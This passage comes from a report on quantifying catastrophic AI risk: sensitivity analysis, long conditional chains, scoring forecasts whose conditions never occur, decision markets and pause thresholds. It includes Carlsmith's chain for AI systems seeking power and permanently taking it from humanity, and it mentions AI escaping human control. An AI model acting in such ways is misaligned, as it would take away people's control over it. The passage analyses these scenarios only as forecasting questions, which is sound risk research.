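In two of the nine models, access to the best AI of the time appeared to reduce the risk. This is partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Such ranges remove the small chance of very high values, which lowers the average even if AI changes nothing about the attackers.

The estimates of AI's effect therefore come from a survey of nine people in one model and from simulated answers, checked by one human expert, in the others, and none of them comes from a trial. The models also leave out any improvement in defences and assume that attackers can get round an AI system's safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

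### Finding the input that matters most

A sensitivity analysis shows how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the result. In this invented example, a forecaster estimates the yearly damage from a kind of AI-assisted fraud. They are 90% sure that each input lies within its range.

| Input | Central estimate | 90% range | Yearly damage if only this input varies | Share of the spread |
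|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 200 | 100 to 400 | $36–144 million | 7% |
| Attempts per actor | 6 | 4 to 9 | $48–108 million | 2% |
| Chance of success | 3% | 1% to 9% | $24–216 million | 17% |
| Average damage per success | $2 million | $0.2–20 million | $7–720 million | 74% |

The central estimates multiply to $72 million. Damage per success dominates, because its range extends tenfold in each direction.

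The last column uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If k is the factor between an input's central estimate and the top of its range, and the inputs are independent, then:

Share of the spread = (ln k)² / sum of (ln k)² for all inputs

The square root of that sum is the logarithm of the combined factor, so the combined factor here is 14.5. The 90% range for the total is therefore about $5 million to $1 billion. Multiplying all the lowest values together and all the highest values together would give a range of $0.8 million to $6.5 billion, which would be right only if the inputs always rose and fell together.

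If researchers ran a perfect trial and learned the exact chance of success, the range would narrow only slightly, to between $6 million and $825 million. Learning the exact damage per success instead would narrow it to between $18 million and $280 million. Measuring the damage would therefore reduce the uncertainty more, even if the chance of success is easier to measure.

The central estimate is also too low to use as the expected damage. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about $270 million, nearly four times the central estimate, because very high values raise the average more than very low values lower it. Murray and colleagues note a similar problem with asking experts for averages, since people find it hard to allow for rare, extreme losses.

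The input that matters most can depend on the question. If AI triples the chance of success and affects nothing else, it triples the expected damage whether each success costs $0.2 million or $20 million. Uncertainty about the damage per success therefore doesn't affect the ratio, but it does matter when deciding whether preventing the extra harm is worth the cost of a pause.

In Righetti's model, the number of deaths and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic both cancel in this way. The sevenfold rise therefore depends mainly on laboratory success and willingness to try, both of which have low grades.

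Varying one input at a time can also miss a large combined effect. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When only their willingness to make an attempt rose, to one attempt per million people, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Raising both brought expected deaths above 100,000. Both could plausibly rise together, because people may be more willing to try something that AI has made easier. Researchers can measure the change in success rate with a trial, but they cannot ethically run an experiment to measure the change in willingness.

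### When long chains give the wrong answer

The nuclear engineers' warning about treating connected events as independent also applies when attackers differ in skill. Suppose a tenth of attackers are experts who succeed at any step 90% of the time, and the rest are novices who succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 18%. Treating the steps of a four-step attack as independent gives an overall success rate of 0.18⁴, or about 0.1%. The true rate is 6.6%, because nearly all the successes come from experts.

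The chain gives the right answer if the forecaster updates the success rate at each step. Half of those who pass the first step are experts, so the success rate at the second step is 50%. It rises to 82% at the third step and 89% at the fourth. Multiplying the first step's 18% by these three rates gives 6.6%.

Righetti allows for this by assuming that people who succeed in the laboratory are more capable than average, and so more likely to succeed at the later steps. The size of this adjustment is a judgement. Murray and colleagues ask each expert to assume that the previous step succeeded. When they simulate the total, they also take all the inputs from one expert at a time, so that one expert's consistently high answers aren't averaged with the others' at each step.

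Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses the best-known long chain to estimate the probability that AI systems able to plan and act on their own will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Each probability in the chain is conditional on the steps before it.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
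| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful ways, on a large scale | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%. Moderate changes to them can alter the total a lot, and adding 15 percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 17%. By 2022, he had raised his estimate to above 10%.

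Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general problem the multiple-stage fallacy. People list many stages, give each a moderate probability, and don't consider how much their view would change if the early stages had happened. Yudkowsky's example is Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six hurdles that Trump had a 50% chance of clearing each time. Trump's win proves little by itself, but a candidate who has cleared three hurdles has usually shown strengths that help with the fourth.

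Another objection is that the list describes only one way for things to go wrong. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that humanity has to get many separate things right and that failing at any one could be enough for disaster. If survival has six requirements and each has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of survival is only 26%. A long list of requirements therefore tends to make either outcome, catastrophe or survival, look unlikely.

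A chain can also produce too high an estimate if it leaves out a necessary step or if people avoid giving very low probabilities. People who use the same steps can still disagree. Reviewers who put their own numbers into Carlsmith's chain reached totals from far below 1% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to above 75% (Soares).

When alternative routes to harm are positively correlated, combining their probabilities as if they were independent makes the total too high, whereas multiplying the probabilities of positively correlated steps within one route makes the estimate too low. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts mentioned earlier, respondents gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe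 would be 85%. If the 18 catastrophes always happened together, it would be 10%.

### Asking for the total as well

Discussing SaferAI's method under the post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a commenter guessed that cybersecurity experts would do better if someone described an AI system's abilities and asked them directly for the annual risk, rather than for estimates of its parts. Jakub Krys, one of SaferAI's modellers, agrees that narrow estimates may combine badly, but sees this as a fault in the risk model rather than in how researchers question experts. Krys also thinks the biggest drawback may be that such models are static and don't capture how behaviour would change after a first attack.

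Halstead and Righetti (2026) used both methods in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They cite evidence that splitting up a question sometimes improves accuracy, but also that simple models usually forecast at least as well as complex ones when data are scarce. Extra inputs are likely to be correlated, which amplifies errors, and they give a researcher more choices that are hard for others to check.

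The scenario was self-spreading malware that destroys data. It assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to overcome the main technical obstacle. The model with separate inputs estimated the added damage from the first major attack at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When asked directly, the median respondent roughly tripled the probability of an attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026. Median expected damage from all such attacks rose two- to fivefold.

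Both methods therefore pointed to a severalfold rise, amounting to billions of dollars. But they relied on the same survey, which had 17 to 21 respondents in each round, all of whom had read a draft of the report. The agreement between the methods is reassuring about the arithmetic, but much less so about the assumptions they share. A large gap would have been more informative, because it would have shown that the respondents didn't believe the model.

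### Whether extinction estimates should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that no version of this method can make estimates of extinction risk reliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024 and reposted with a new preface in 2026, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

- **Induction** uses the record of similar events, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no similar events. Extinct animals and the industrial revolution can't show how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
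- **Deduction** uses a reliable theory of how the event would come about. Physics helps to provide one for asteroid impacts, but there is none for AI.
- **Subjective judgement** is what remains. They regard such estimates as guesses that look more rigorous because they are numbers. A good record on common events also doesn't show skill at judging events that are unique or extremely rare.

The rest of their case is about political legitimacy. A government that restricts people has to be able to explain why, especially when the burden is heavy and falls on some people more than others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly. They argue that a state shouldn't limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and that a forecaster's unexplained 10% is only such a belief.

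Forecasters can answer the argument from induction by pointing out that events that look unique often belong to broader classes, a point Narayanan and Kapoor quote from Tetlock. Greece would have been the first country to leave the euro, but its exit would also have been one of many failed negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this approach can work in geopolitics, but reply that extinction from AI is much less like any past event.

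Halstead and Righetti defend numbers on more practical grounds, although they are writing about cyberattacks. They argue that the usual alternative to a rough number is an intuition, which can be just as biased and is harder to examine. Numbers show where people disagree, and an estimate that is right to within a factor of ten can still help with a decision. They acknowledge that readers tend to give precise figures too much weight, so they use wide ranges and written explanations.

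This defence works well for the cyber and biological models, where at least some inputs are based on data. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept much of it. They limit their objection to existential risk in their preface, and Narayanan advises LEAP, the expert panel whose forecasts appear in earlier sections. They also don't object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the evidence is hard to answer for extinction. Carlsmith's chain makes the reasoning easier to follow, but its later steps have no more data behind them than the total does. But the criticism doesn't show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments have to set priorities and rightly don't worry much about alien invasions. That is also a judgement about probability made without a tested method. A government that ignores extinction from AI is relying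 on an unproven estimate too, although it doesn't have to justify restricting anyone.

### Grading the estimates

In this table, "strong" means we have data on the quantity itself. "Moderate" means we have data on something close to it, or forecasts that can now be checked. "Weak" means we have mostly expert judgement, and "very weak" means we have only judgement about something nobody has observed.

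| Estimate | Best evidence so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| How many people have the education and money for a biological attack | Statistics on degrees and wealth | Strong |
| When AI will reach a given test score | Forecasts with known results, which were often too late | Moderate |
| How often beginners with AI complete laboratory tasks | One trial with 153 people | Moderate for the AI systems it tested, weak for newer ones |
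| Damage from an epidemic or cyberattack | Records of past events | Moderate for typical events, weak for the largest |
| How many criminal groups would attack, and how often | Incomplete threat reports | Weak |
| How a benchmark score changes an attacker's chance of success | Panels of five and nine experts | Weak |
| The same, from simulated experts | One comparison with nine people, close on probabilities but not on quantities | Weak |
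| How many people would try to cause an epidemic | A few loosely comparable cases that differ tenfold | Weak |
| Risk of an epidemic after a threshold, asked as one number | Surveys whose conditional estimates didn't match later forecasts | Weak |
| How much new safeguards or a pause would reduce the risk | Surveys about measures that nobody has fully tried | Very weak |
| Risk of extinction from AI | Judgement, with or without a chain of steps | Very weak |

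## Scoring forecasts whose conditions may never occur

Researchers could give more of these estimates a better grade if they could compare the forecasts behind them with what happened. They make this comparison with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Scoring a tree is difficult because most of its probabilities depend on conditions that won't occur. A pause makes this harder because nobody can then see what would have happened without it.

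### The Brier and logarithmic scores

For a yes-or-no event, let p be the stated probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score of a single forecast is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better. The logarithmic score, or log score, here uses natural logarithms:

Log score = ln(p) if the event happens, or ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

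Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. The table shows the average score someone should expect if they believe an event has a 70% chance. It also includes an improper rule, the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
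| 70% | 0.21 | −0.611 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.765 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.30 |

Honesty gives the best result in the Brier and log columns. Under the plain-distance rule, the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain.

The algebra for the Brier score is short. Someone who believes q and states p expects a score of:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

They can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if p equals q. For the log score, stating p instead of q worsens the expected score by D(q ‖ p), the divergence used to calculate VOI, which is also zero only if p equals q. A rule can be proper without being useful. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of paying an expert $5 whatever they say, which gives them no reason to lie or to be accurate.

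The Brier and log scores penalize errors about rare events very differently. Suppose the true chance of a harm is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. Their expected Brier score worsens by 0.00008, less than the 0.0001 it would worsen if they said a fair coin had a 51% chance of landing heads. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the tenfold error is about 70 times the penalty for the error about the coin. That makes the log score more suitable for catastrophes, but Chen and colleagues exclude it from their analysis because anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

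### Scoring a tree one node at a time

The log score also suits trees because of the chain rule. The probability of a branch is a product, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

ln P(T and R and U) = ln P(T) + ln P(R | T) + ln P(U | T and R)

The score for a whole branch is therefore the sum of the scores for its nodes, and researchers can score each node as it resolves. They could add up Brier scores too, but the total wouldn't equal the Brier score for the branch.

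In this example, forecaster A gave the probabilities in the invented power-grid tree, and forecaster B gave different ones. An AI system passes the break-in test in time, the developers don't pause, and no major attack follows by the end of 2030.

| What happened | Probability A gave it | Probability B gave it | A's log score | B's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system reached the threshold | 20% | 60% | −1.609 | −0.511 |
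| Developers didn't pause | 50% | 80% | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| No attack followed | 85% | 70% | −0.163 | −0.357 |
| Whole branch | 8.5% | 33.6% | −2.465 | −1.091 |

B has the better total because B gave the actual branch about four times the probability that A did. But B's lead comes entirely from the threshold and the pause, and A forecast the harm better. Someone who used the total to choose an adviser on the harm would choose B. Scoring each kind of node separately avoids this mistake. The risk is real because short-run accuracy had almost no relationship to estimates of catastrophe in the 2022 tournament.

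### Forecasts that never get a score

Researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs. In the example, they could score three of A's five probabilities. They couldn't score the risk of an attack after a pause or the risk if no system reached the threshold, because neither situation arose. With ten yes-or-no nodes before the ultimate question, a full tree contains 2,047 probabilities. Only one branch can happen, so researchers could score only 11 of them.

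Conditions that never occur shrink the sample in a survey. If each of 100 conditional forecasts has a condition with a 10% chance of occurring, researchers can expect to score about ten. Those ten might not be independent tests, because AI thresholds tend to be reached together when progress is fast. Researchers would then learn how well people forecast when progress is fast, but almost nothing about how well they would have done if it had been slow.

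The forecasts that get scored also tend to be those that imply smaller changes to an estimate. If a node's occurrence would multiply someone's estimate by 50, they must consider that node at most 2% likely. The conditional forecasts that would most change a decision are therefore among the hardest to check.

Forecasters also have less reason to take care over forecasts whose conditions are unlikely. If someone believes the risk after a node is 10% but carelessly writes 30%, their expected Brier score worsens by 0.04 if the node happens. If the node has only a 1% chance of happening, the expected penalty falls to 0.0004. Reporting their true belief still gives them the best expected score, but few people would notice the difference. Prediction markets have a similar difficulty because they must refund bets when a condition fails, which Astral Codex Ten gives as one reason they have been slow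 to offer conditional questions. If the condition has a 1% chance, a bettor should expect a refund and no profit 99 times out of 100.

Scoring only the forecasts whose conditions occur can still be fair, because a forecast of P(U | c) is a claim about what happens if c occurs. It stops being fair when the forecasts themselves influence whether c occurs.

### Why a rare harm would take centuries to check

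Even when the condition occurs, the harm may be too rare to show which forecasters were right. The 2025 biology survey gave annual risks of a major epidemic of 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% once AI matches a team of virologists. If the true risk is then 1.5%, the record of epidemics alone may not be enough to show it.

Each year's result changes the odds between the two figures by its likelihood ratio:

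- A year with an epidemic multiplies the odds by 1.5% / 0.3%, or 5.
- A year without one multiplies them by 98.5% / 99.7%, or 0.988.

If the true risk is 1.5%, the average change in the logarithm of the odds in a year is:

0.015 × ln(5) + 0.985 × ln(0.985 / 0.997) = 0.02414 − 0.01193 = 0.01221

Someone who starts with even odds needs a total of ln(20), or 2.996, to reach odds of 20 to 1. The number of years needed on average is therefore:

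2.996 / 0.01221 ≈ 245

Over 245 years, an annual risk of 1.5% would produce about 3.7 epidemics and an annual risk of 0.3% about 0.7. Two epidemics in quick succession could, by chance, shorten the wait by moving the odds to nearly 25 to 1 in favour of 1.5%. If the true risk is 0.3%, reaching 20 to 1 in favour of that figure takes longer, about 414 years.

The calculation assumes that the years are independent and that the risk stays constant. AI systems and safeguards change so quickly that the risk the experts estimated will probably change within a few years. The record of epidemics will therefore never show whether 1.5% was right for 2028.

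Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in an interview that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Karger still wants to record them, as economists have surveyed forecasters about inflation since the 1960s, so that people can see where others start from and how their views change.

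### When a trigger removes the evidence

If the trigger always works, so that developers pause every time a system passes the break-in test, nobody can observe the branch in which they continue. Forecaster A put the risk of an attack if they continued at 15%, but a forecast of 90% or 0.1% would have received the same score. Yet the justification for pausing depends on this estimate. If no attack follows a pause, people who think the pause prevented one and people who think it was pointless can both claim that events support them.

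Developers might pause on some occasions and not on others, which would provide evidence about both branches. That evidence would be hard to interpret because developers who ignore a trigger probably also differ from those who pause, for example by having weaker safeguards.

Forecasters may also have a reason to lie if their answers influence the decision. Chen and colleagues trace the problem to a 1999 proposal by the economist Robin Hanson for decision markets. A decision-maker would run one prediction market for each possible action, use the forecasts to choose one, and cancel the bets on the others. The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this design doesn't give people the incentive for accuracy that an ordinary prediction market does.

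Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the higher forecast chance of making a profit. The current forecasts are two-thirds for solar and two-fifths for wind. The last expert to take part agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. If this expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they had nothing to correct in that forecast. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the expert considers the worse investment, and the expert expects to be rewarded for correcting the solar forecast.

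The same thing could happen with a pause. In this invented example, a government will choose whichever option has the lower forecast risk of disaster.

| | Risk if developers continue | Risk if they pause |
|---|---|---|
| Current forecast | 4% | 5% |
| What the expert believes | 20% | 5% |
| What the expert reports | 20% | 30% |

An honest report would lead the government to pause. Nobody would then observe the outcome of continuing, so the expert would earn nothing for discovering that it is five times as dangerous as people thought. The false report leads the government to continue, and the expert can expect to improve on the current Brier score by (0.20 − 0.04)², or 0.0256. The false report also raises the risk of disaster from 5% to 20%, by the expert's own estimate.

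Chen and colleagues assume experts have no preference between the actions, which is unrealistic for a pause because most experts would presumably care more about a disaster than about their score. Someone who owns shares in an AI company, or has campaigned for a pause, could have a stronger motive to mislead than any scoring rule would create.

### Keeping every action possible

Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule can guarantee that an expert will forecast honestly if the decision-maker always picks an action with certainty. Chen and colleagues extended the result to markets with many experts, where honesty is the best policy only if the decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are.

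The proof uses two experts who disagree only about what would happen if the decision-maker took an action that will never be taken. Because that outcome is never observed, a given report would earn either expert the same expected score. The same report is therefore best for both, and it can't be honest for both because they hold different beliefs.

If every action has some chance, a simple correction restores the incentive:

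Corrected score = ordinary score / chance of taking the action that was taken

If the government in the example has a 99% chance of pausing and a 1% chance of continuing, the correction multiplies the expert's score by 100 when the government continues. The 1% and the 100 cancel out, so the expert expects the same reward as if both branches were visible. An honest report now earns an expected 0.0256. The false report earns that too, but loses 0.25², or 0.0625, for misstating the risk of a pause, so the expert would do better to stay silent than to submit it. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students have no reason to neglect any question if each one might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for proportionally more.

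The chance can be as small as the decision-maker likes, and they can set it after seeing the final forecasts. But a government that considers continuing too dangerous would still have to continue occasionally to give its forecasters a reason to be honest. With forecaster A's figures, continuing raises the risk of an attack from 5% to 15%, so a 1% chance of continuing adds 0.1 percentage points. A government might accept that if the attack would cause a week-long power cut. If it would cause human extinction, 0.1 percentage points would mean about eight million expected deaths. Lowering the chance of continuing to one in a million would reduce the danger, but the correction would then multiply some payments by a million.

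The promise is also hard to believe. Once the government has the forecasts, it gains nothing more by continuing if the draw requires it to. Experts who expect it to back out have the same incentive to lie as before. Chen and colleagues call the requirement "possibly noncredible".

Random choice is much easier to accept for some kinds of escalation. A company could choose at random between two safeguards it considers about equally good, or randomise the order in which countries get a new system. This would provide evidence about the safeguards, though not about a pause.

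Later work hasn't removed the requirement that the decision-maker choose at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a decision market in which people trade securities rather than submit probabilities, which should make such markets easier to run. The requirement remains because the expected payoffs are the same as in the earlier design.

Chen and colleagues also suggest asking one expert to recommend an action and paying them based on the result, for example with a share of the company's profit. The decision-maker can then always follow the advice. Some versions also reward an accurate forecast for the recommended action, but none rewards accurate forecasts for the rejected actions. A government that paused on such advice would have no tested estimate of the risk of continuing. It would therefore have little to show critics like Narayanan and Kapoor,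 who want governments to explain the probabilities they act on. The method fails if the result is extinction, because the expert would not be alive to lose the payment.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters against each other because a real outcome may never arrive. The organiser randomly assigns very accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams can get their scores within days, even if the question is about the distant future or a branch that will never happen.

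The method assumes that the best way to predict what careful people will conclude is to think carefully about the question. If everyone else does this, nobody can gain by doing something different. But the teams could also do well by colluding, or by all making the same lazy guess, so the organiser needs rules that make those strategies impractical.

Karger and colleagues regard the results as a "silver standard", to be trusted only where they reduce noise or bias or help to predict real events. They recommend asking for a reciprocal forecast alongside every ordinary forecast that will take years to resolve. In the short run, people who are good at one kind of forecast tend to be good at the other, but nobody has yet been able to test whether this holds over decades.

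Reciprocal scores can show whether forecasters are working seriously and understand how their peers think, but they can't expose a mistake that everyone shares. If both teams put the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and it is really 1.5%, both get perfect scores. Forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem in 2026 could have predicted one another very well. The method also gives dissenters a reason to hide their views, since someone who believes 10% but expects the other team to say 1% gets the best score by answering 1%. Karger and colleagues suggest also asking for people's own forecasts, which at least keeps a record of the disagreement.

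### Asking about nearer and smaller harms

Smaller harms are more common, so forecasts about them can be checked against real outcomes sooner. If a smaller kind of epidemic were ten times as likely, the two figures would be 15% and 3%, and by the same calculation it would take about 23 years to tell them apart instead of 245.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard that combines forecasts from leading AI models, is built around this kind of range. The models search the web and submit new forecasts every week for harms of different sizes and dates, including biological and cyber risks and catastrophes from any cause. Fatigue doesn't limit how many questions the models can answer, so the institute can ask about far more outcomes than in a survey of people. It can then score the answers about small, near-term harms while the larger questions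 remain open.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its human panel, LEAP, for a similar forecast about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, it is as likely to come by 2035 as later. The next decade could therefore help to settle the disagreement between the public and the other two groups.

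Evidence on cybercrime will come sooner, with new data every year. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the figures were $46 billion and $70 billion. However, at most one of these two sets of forecasts can be scored, and it won't be clear which until 2030.

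A good record of forecasting small harms is evidence of skill at forecasting large ones only if the two have similar causes. The panel most often expected the 50-death event to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Forecasting such events well would therefore be weak evidence of skill at forecasting engineered epidemics, and even weaker evidence of skill at forecasting AI systems escaping human control. The relationship between small and large harms could also change after the first serious incident, if governments respond with measures that make larger disasters less likely.

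In March 2027, the Forecasting Research Institute can test AIRO's conditional forecasts differently, by checking whether the models' estimates changed as the models had predicted. But the models could pass this test by making the same mistake on both dates.

### What coherence can prove

Coherence checks can prove, without any outcomes, that some forecasts are worse than they need to be. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that a system reaches a threshold and an 80% chance that none does. Changing these to 25% and 75% makes them add up to 100%. It also improves the sum of the two Brier scores from 1.13 to 1.125 if a system reaches the threshold, and from 0.13 to 0.125 if none does. Any incoherent set of probabilities can be changed in this way to score better whatever happens.

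The gain in this example is tiny, and the correction doesn't show whether the threshold's true chance is 25% or 90%. The risk of an attack without a pause can be 15% in one coherent tree and 0.1% in another. These checks can identify forecasters who haven't thought through their answers, but they can't be used to choose between those who have.

### Worlds that researchers can replay

In a computer game, researchers can observe the branch that a real decision would hide. Lee and colleagues use the strategy game Freeciv to separate three kinds of forecast:

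- **P(Y)** is an ordinary forecast that some event Y will happen.
- **P(Y | X)** is the chance of Y in games where X happened by itself. Civilisations that become republics, for example, may already have been richer than the rest.
- **P(Y | do(X))** is the chance of Y if someone makes X happen, as the researchers do when they alter a saved game.

A government considering a pause needs the forecast with do(X). Lee and colleagues have tried a gift of 500 gold as well as the switch to a republic. Researchers could use the same method to test something closer to a pause, by halting a civilisation's research in one copy of the game and letting it continue in another. They could then score the forecasts for both branches without leaving a real decision about a dangerous technology to a lottery.

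Replays also make forecasts of rare events testable. Lee and colleagues suggest running the same game many times with different random events and comparing forecasts with how often each outcome occurs. In 10,000 replays, a disaster with a 1.5% chance would happen about 150 times and one with a 0.3% chance about 30 times, so the two would be easy to tell apart.

It is less clear how well the game measures skill at forecasting the real world. Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' scores in the game with their scores on ForecastBench's questions about real data series. The correlation was 0.63 for game events 30 turns ahead. At longer ranges it was between 0.17 and 0.48, and not always statistically significant. The game therefore seems to measure some of the same skill, at least for short-range questions.

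The long-range results are discouraging. Across nine models, the average Brier score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210 turns, where answering 50% every time would have done better. The models made very few mistakes on questions about the current state of the game, so they weren't misreading the reports. There is no useful comparison with people yet. In a pilot with ten participants and 24 questions, the group's average forecast did no better than spreading the probability evenly across the possible answers.

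Freeciv also has fixed rules and simple computer-controlled opponents. Lee and colleagues warn that skill in the game may not carry over to a world with adaptive, human-like adversaries. The effect of a real pause would depend heavily on how rival companies and governments reacted. Astral Codex Ten offers a more hopeful view that, even if the real world is harder to forecast than the game, the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting may be similar in both. If so, the game could be used to identify which forecasters, human or AI, are good at comparing a pause with no pause, but not to measure how dangerous it would be to continue developing a real AI system.

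## Deciding which threshold should trigger a pause

A forecast of harm can't justify a pause by itself, because a pause has costs and might not prevent the harm. The simplest decision rule compares the average result of pausing with the average result of continuing. Once a system has reached a threshold, the rule needs four inputs:

- **p** is the probability of the harm if developers continue.
- **e** is the share of that probability that a pause would remove.
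- **L** is the loss if the harm happens.
- **C** is the cost of the pause.

Continuing has an expected loss of p × L. Pausing has an expected loss of (1 − e) × p × L, plus the cost C. Pausing is therefore better when:

p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the break-even probability, C / (e × L). Developers should pause if p is higher than that.

In this invented example, a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion and a pause would cost $100 billion. A forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% once the threshold is crossed and thinks a pause would remove 40% of that risk. The expected benefit of pausing is 2% × 40% × $20 trillion, or $160 billion, which is more than the pause would cost, so the developers should pause. The pause would break even at a risk of 1.25%.

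| Input | Central estimate | 90% range | Benefit if only this input varies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 2% | 0.5% to 8% | $40–640 billion | $100 billion |
| Share a pause removes | 40% | 20% to 80% | $80–320 billion | $100 billion |
| Loss | $20 trillion | $5–80 trillion | $40–640 billion | $100 billion |
| Cost of the pause | $100 billion | $33–300 billion | $160 billion | $33–300 billion |

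Changing any one of the four inputs within its range can reverse the answer. Real disagreements are often much wider than these ranges. In the second biology panel, the upper quartile of the risk estimates was 200 times the lower quartile.

If the four inputs are independent and their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the benefit has only about a 63% chance of exceeding the cost. But very high values raise the average benefit to about $360 billion and the average cost to about $125 billion. Someone who wants to be 90% sure that a pause is worthwhile would therefore continue, while someone who compares averages would pause.

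The value of p should be estimated as if developers had already taken any effective precautions that are less disruptive than a pause. If the 2025 biology survey's findings on safeguards are accurate, for example, safeguards would remove most of the added risk and leave little for a pause to remove.

The loss is hardest to value when the harm is extinction. The economist Charles Jones calculates that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). In some of his scenarios, the figure is above 20%. These figures are for spending on safety and don't show that a pause would work. With a loss this large, the cost of a pause matters much less than whether it would reduce the risk at all, and the evidence on that is very weak.

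### Thresholds as alarms

Developers and governments have to choose a trigger before they know whether any system will reach it. They can compare triggers as they would compare alarms, using three properties:

- **Firing rate** is the chance that the trigger goes off, P(T).
- **Share of risk** is how much of the baseline risk lies on branches where it goes off, or P(T) × P(U | T) / P(U).
- **Lead time** is how long before the harm it goes off.

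A trigger's relative risk is the share of the risk it covers divided by its firing rate. A trigger that is certain to fire covers all of the risk but has a relative risk of only 1, so it doesn't help decide when to pause.

The superforecasters' survey of sixteen scenarios has the numbers needed for the first two properties. McCaslin and colleagues report a 2.82% chance that two of its nodes both happen: experts judge extinction-level viruses feasible, and AI systems kill a million people without an effective response. On that branch, the risk of extinction rises from 0.94% to 6.21%. Its share of the risk is:

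2.82% × 6.21% / 0.94% ≈ 19%

A pause triggered by this pair of events would not affect the other 81% of the risk. Even if the pause always worked, it would reduce the baseline risk only from 0.94% to 0.76%. If it removed 40% of the risk on that branch, the baseline would fall to 0.87%. About 94% of these pauses would also be false alarms, in the sense that extinction would not have happened by 2100 even without a pause.

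Adding conditions would make the alarm more specific but wouldn't cover more of the risk. If the survey's other two nodes also happened, the relative risk would be 10.7 instead of 6.6. But those futures are a subset of the 2.82%, so they can't contain more than 19% of the risk.

These figures share the survey's weaknesses, including its dependence on one person's high estimate. The averages from the main survey are even less suitable because they give the million-deaths node a 6% chance and a relative risk of 23, which would put 138% of the risk on one branch. The sixteen scenarios avoid this problem because their probabilities add up to 100%.

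The best trigger also depends on the cost of a pause. The expected net benefit of committing to a trigger in advance is:

P(T) × (p × e × L − C)

This table extends the invented example, with a baseline risk of 1%. The trial in the second row is the threshold from that example.

| Trigger | Firing rate | Share of risk | Relative risk | Share a pause removes | Net benefit if a pause costs $100 billion | Net benefit if it costs $150 billion |
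|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High test score | 60% | 75% | 1.25 | 50% | $15 billion | −$15 billion |
| Trial showing large uplift | 20% | 40% | 2 | 40% | $12 billion | $2 billion |
| Serious incident | 2% | 20% | 10 | 10% | $2 billion | $1 billion |

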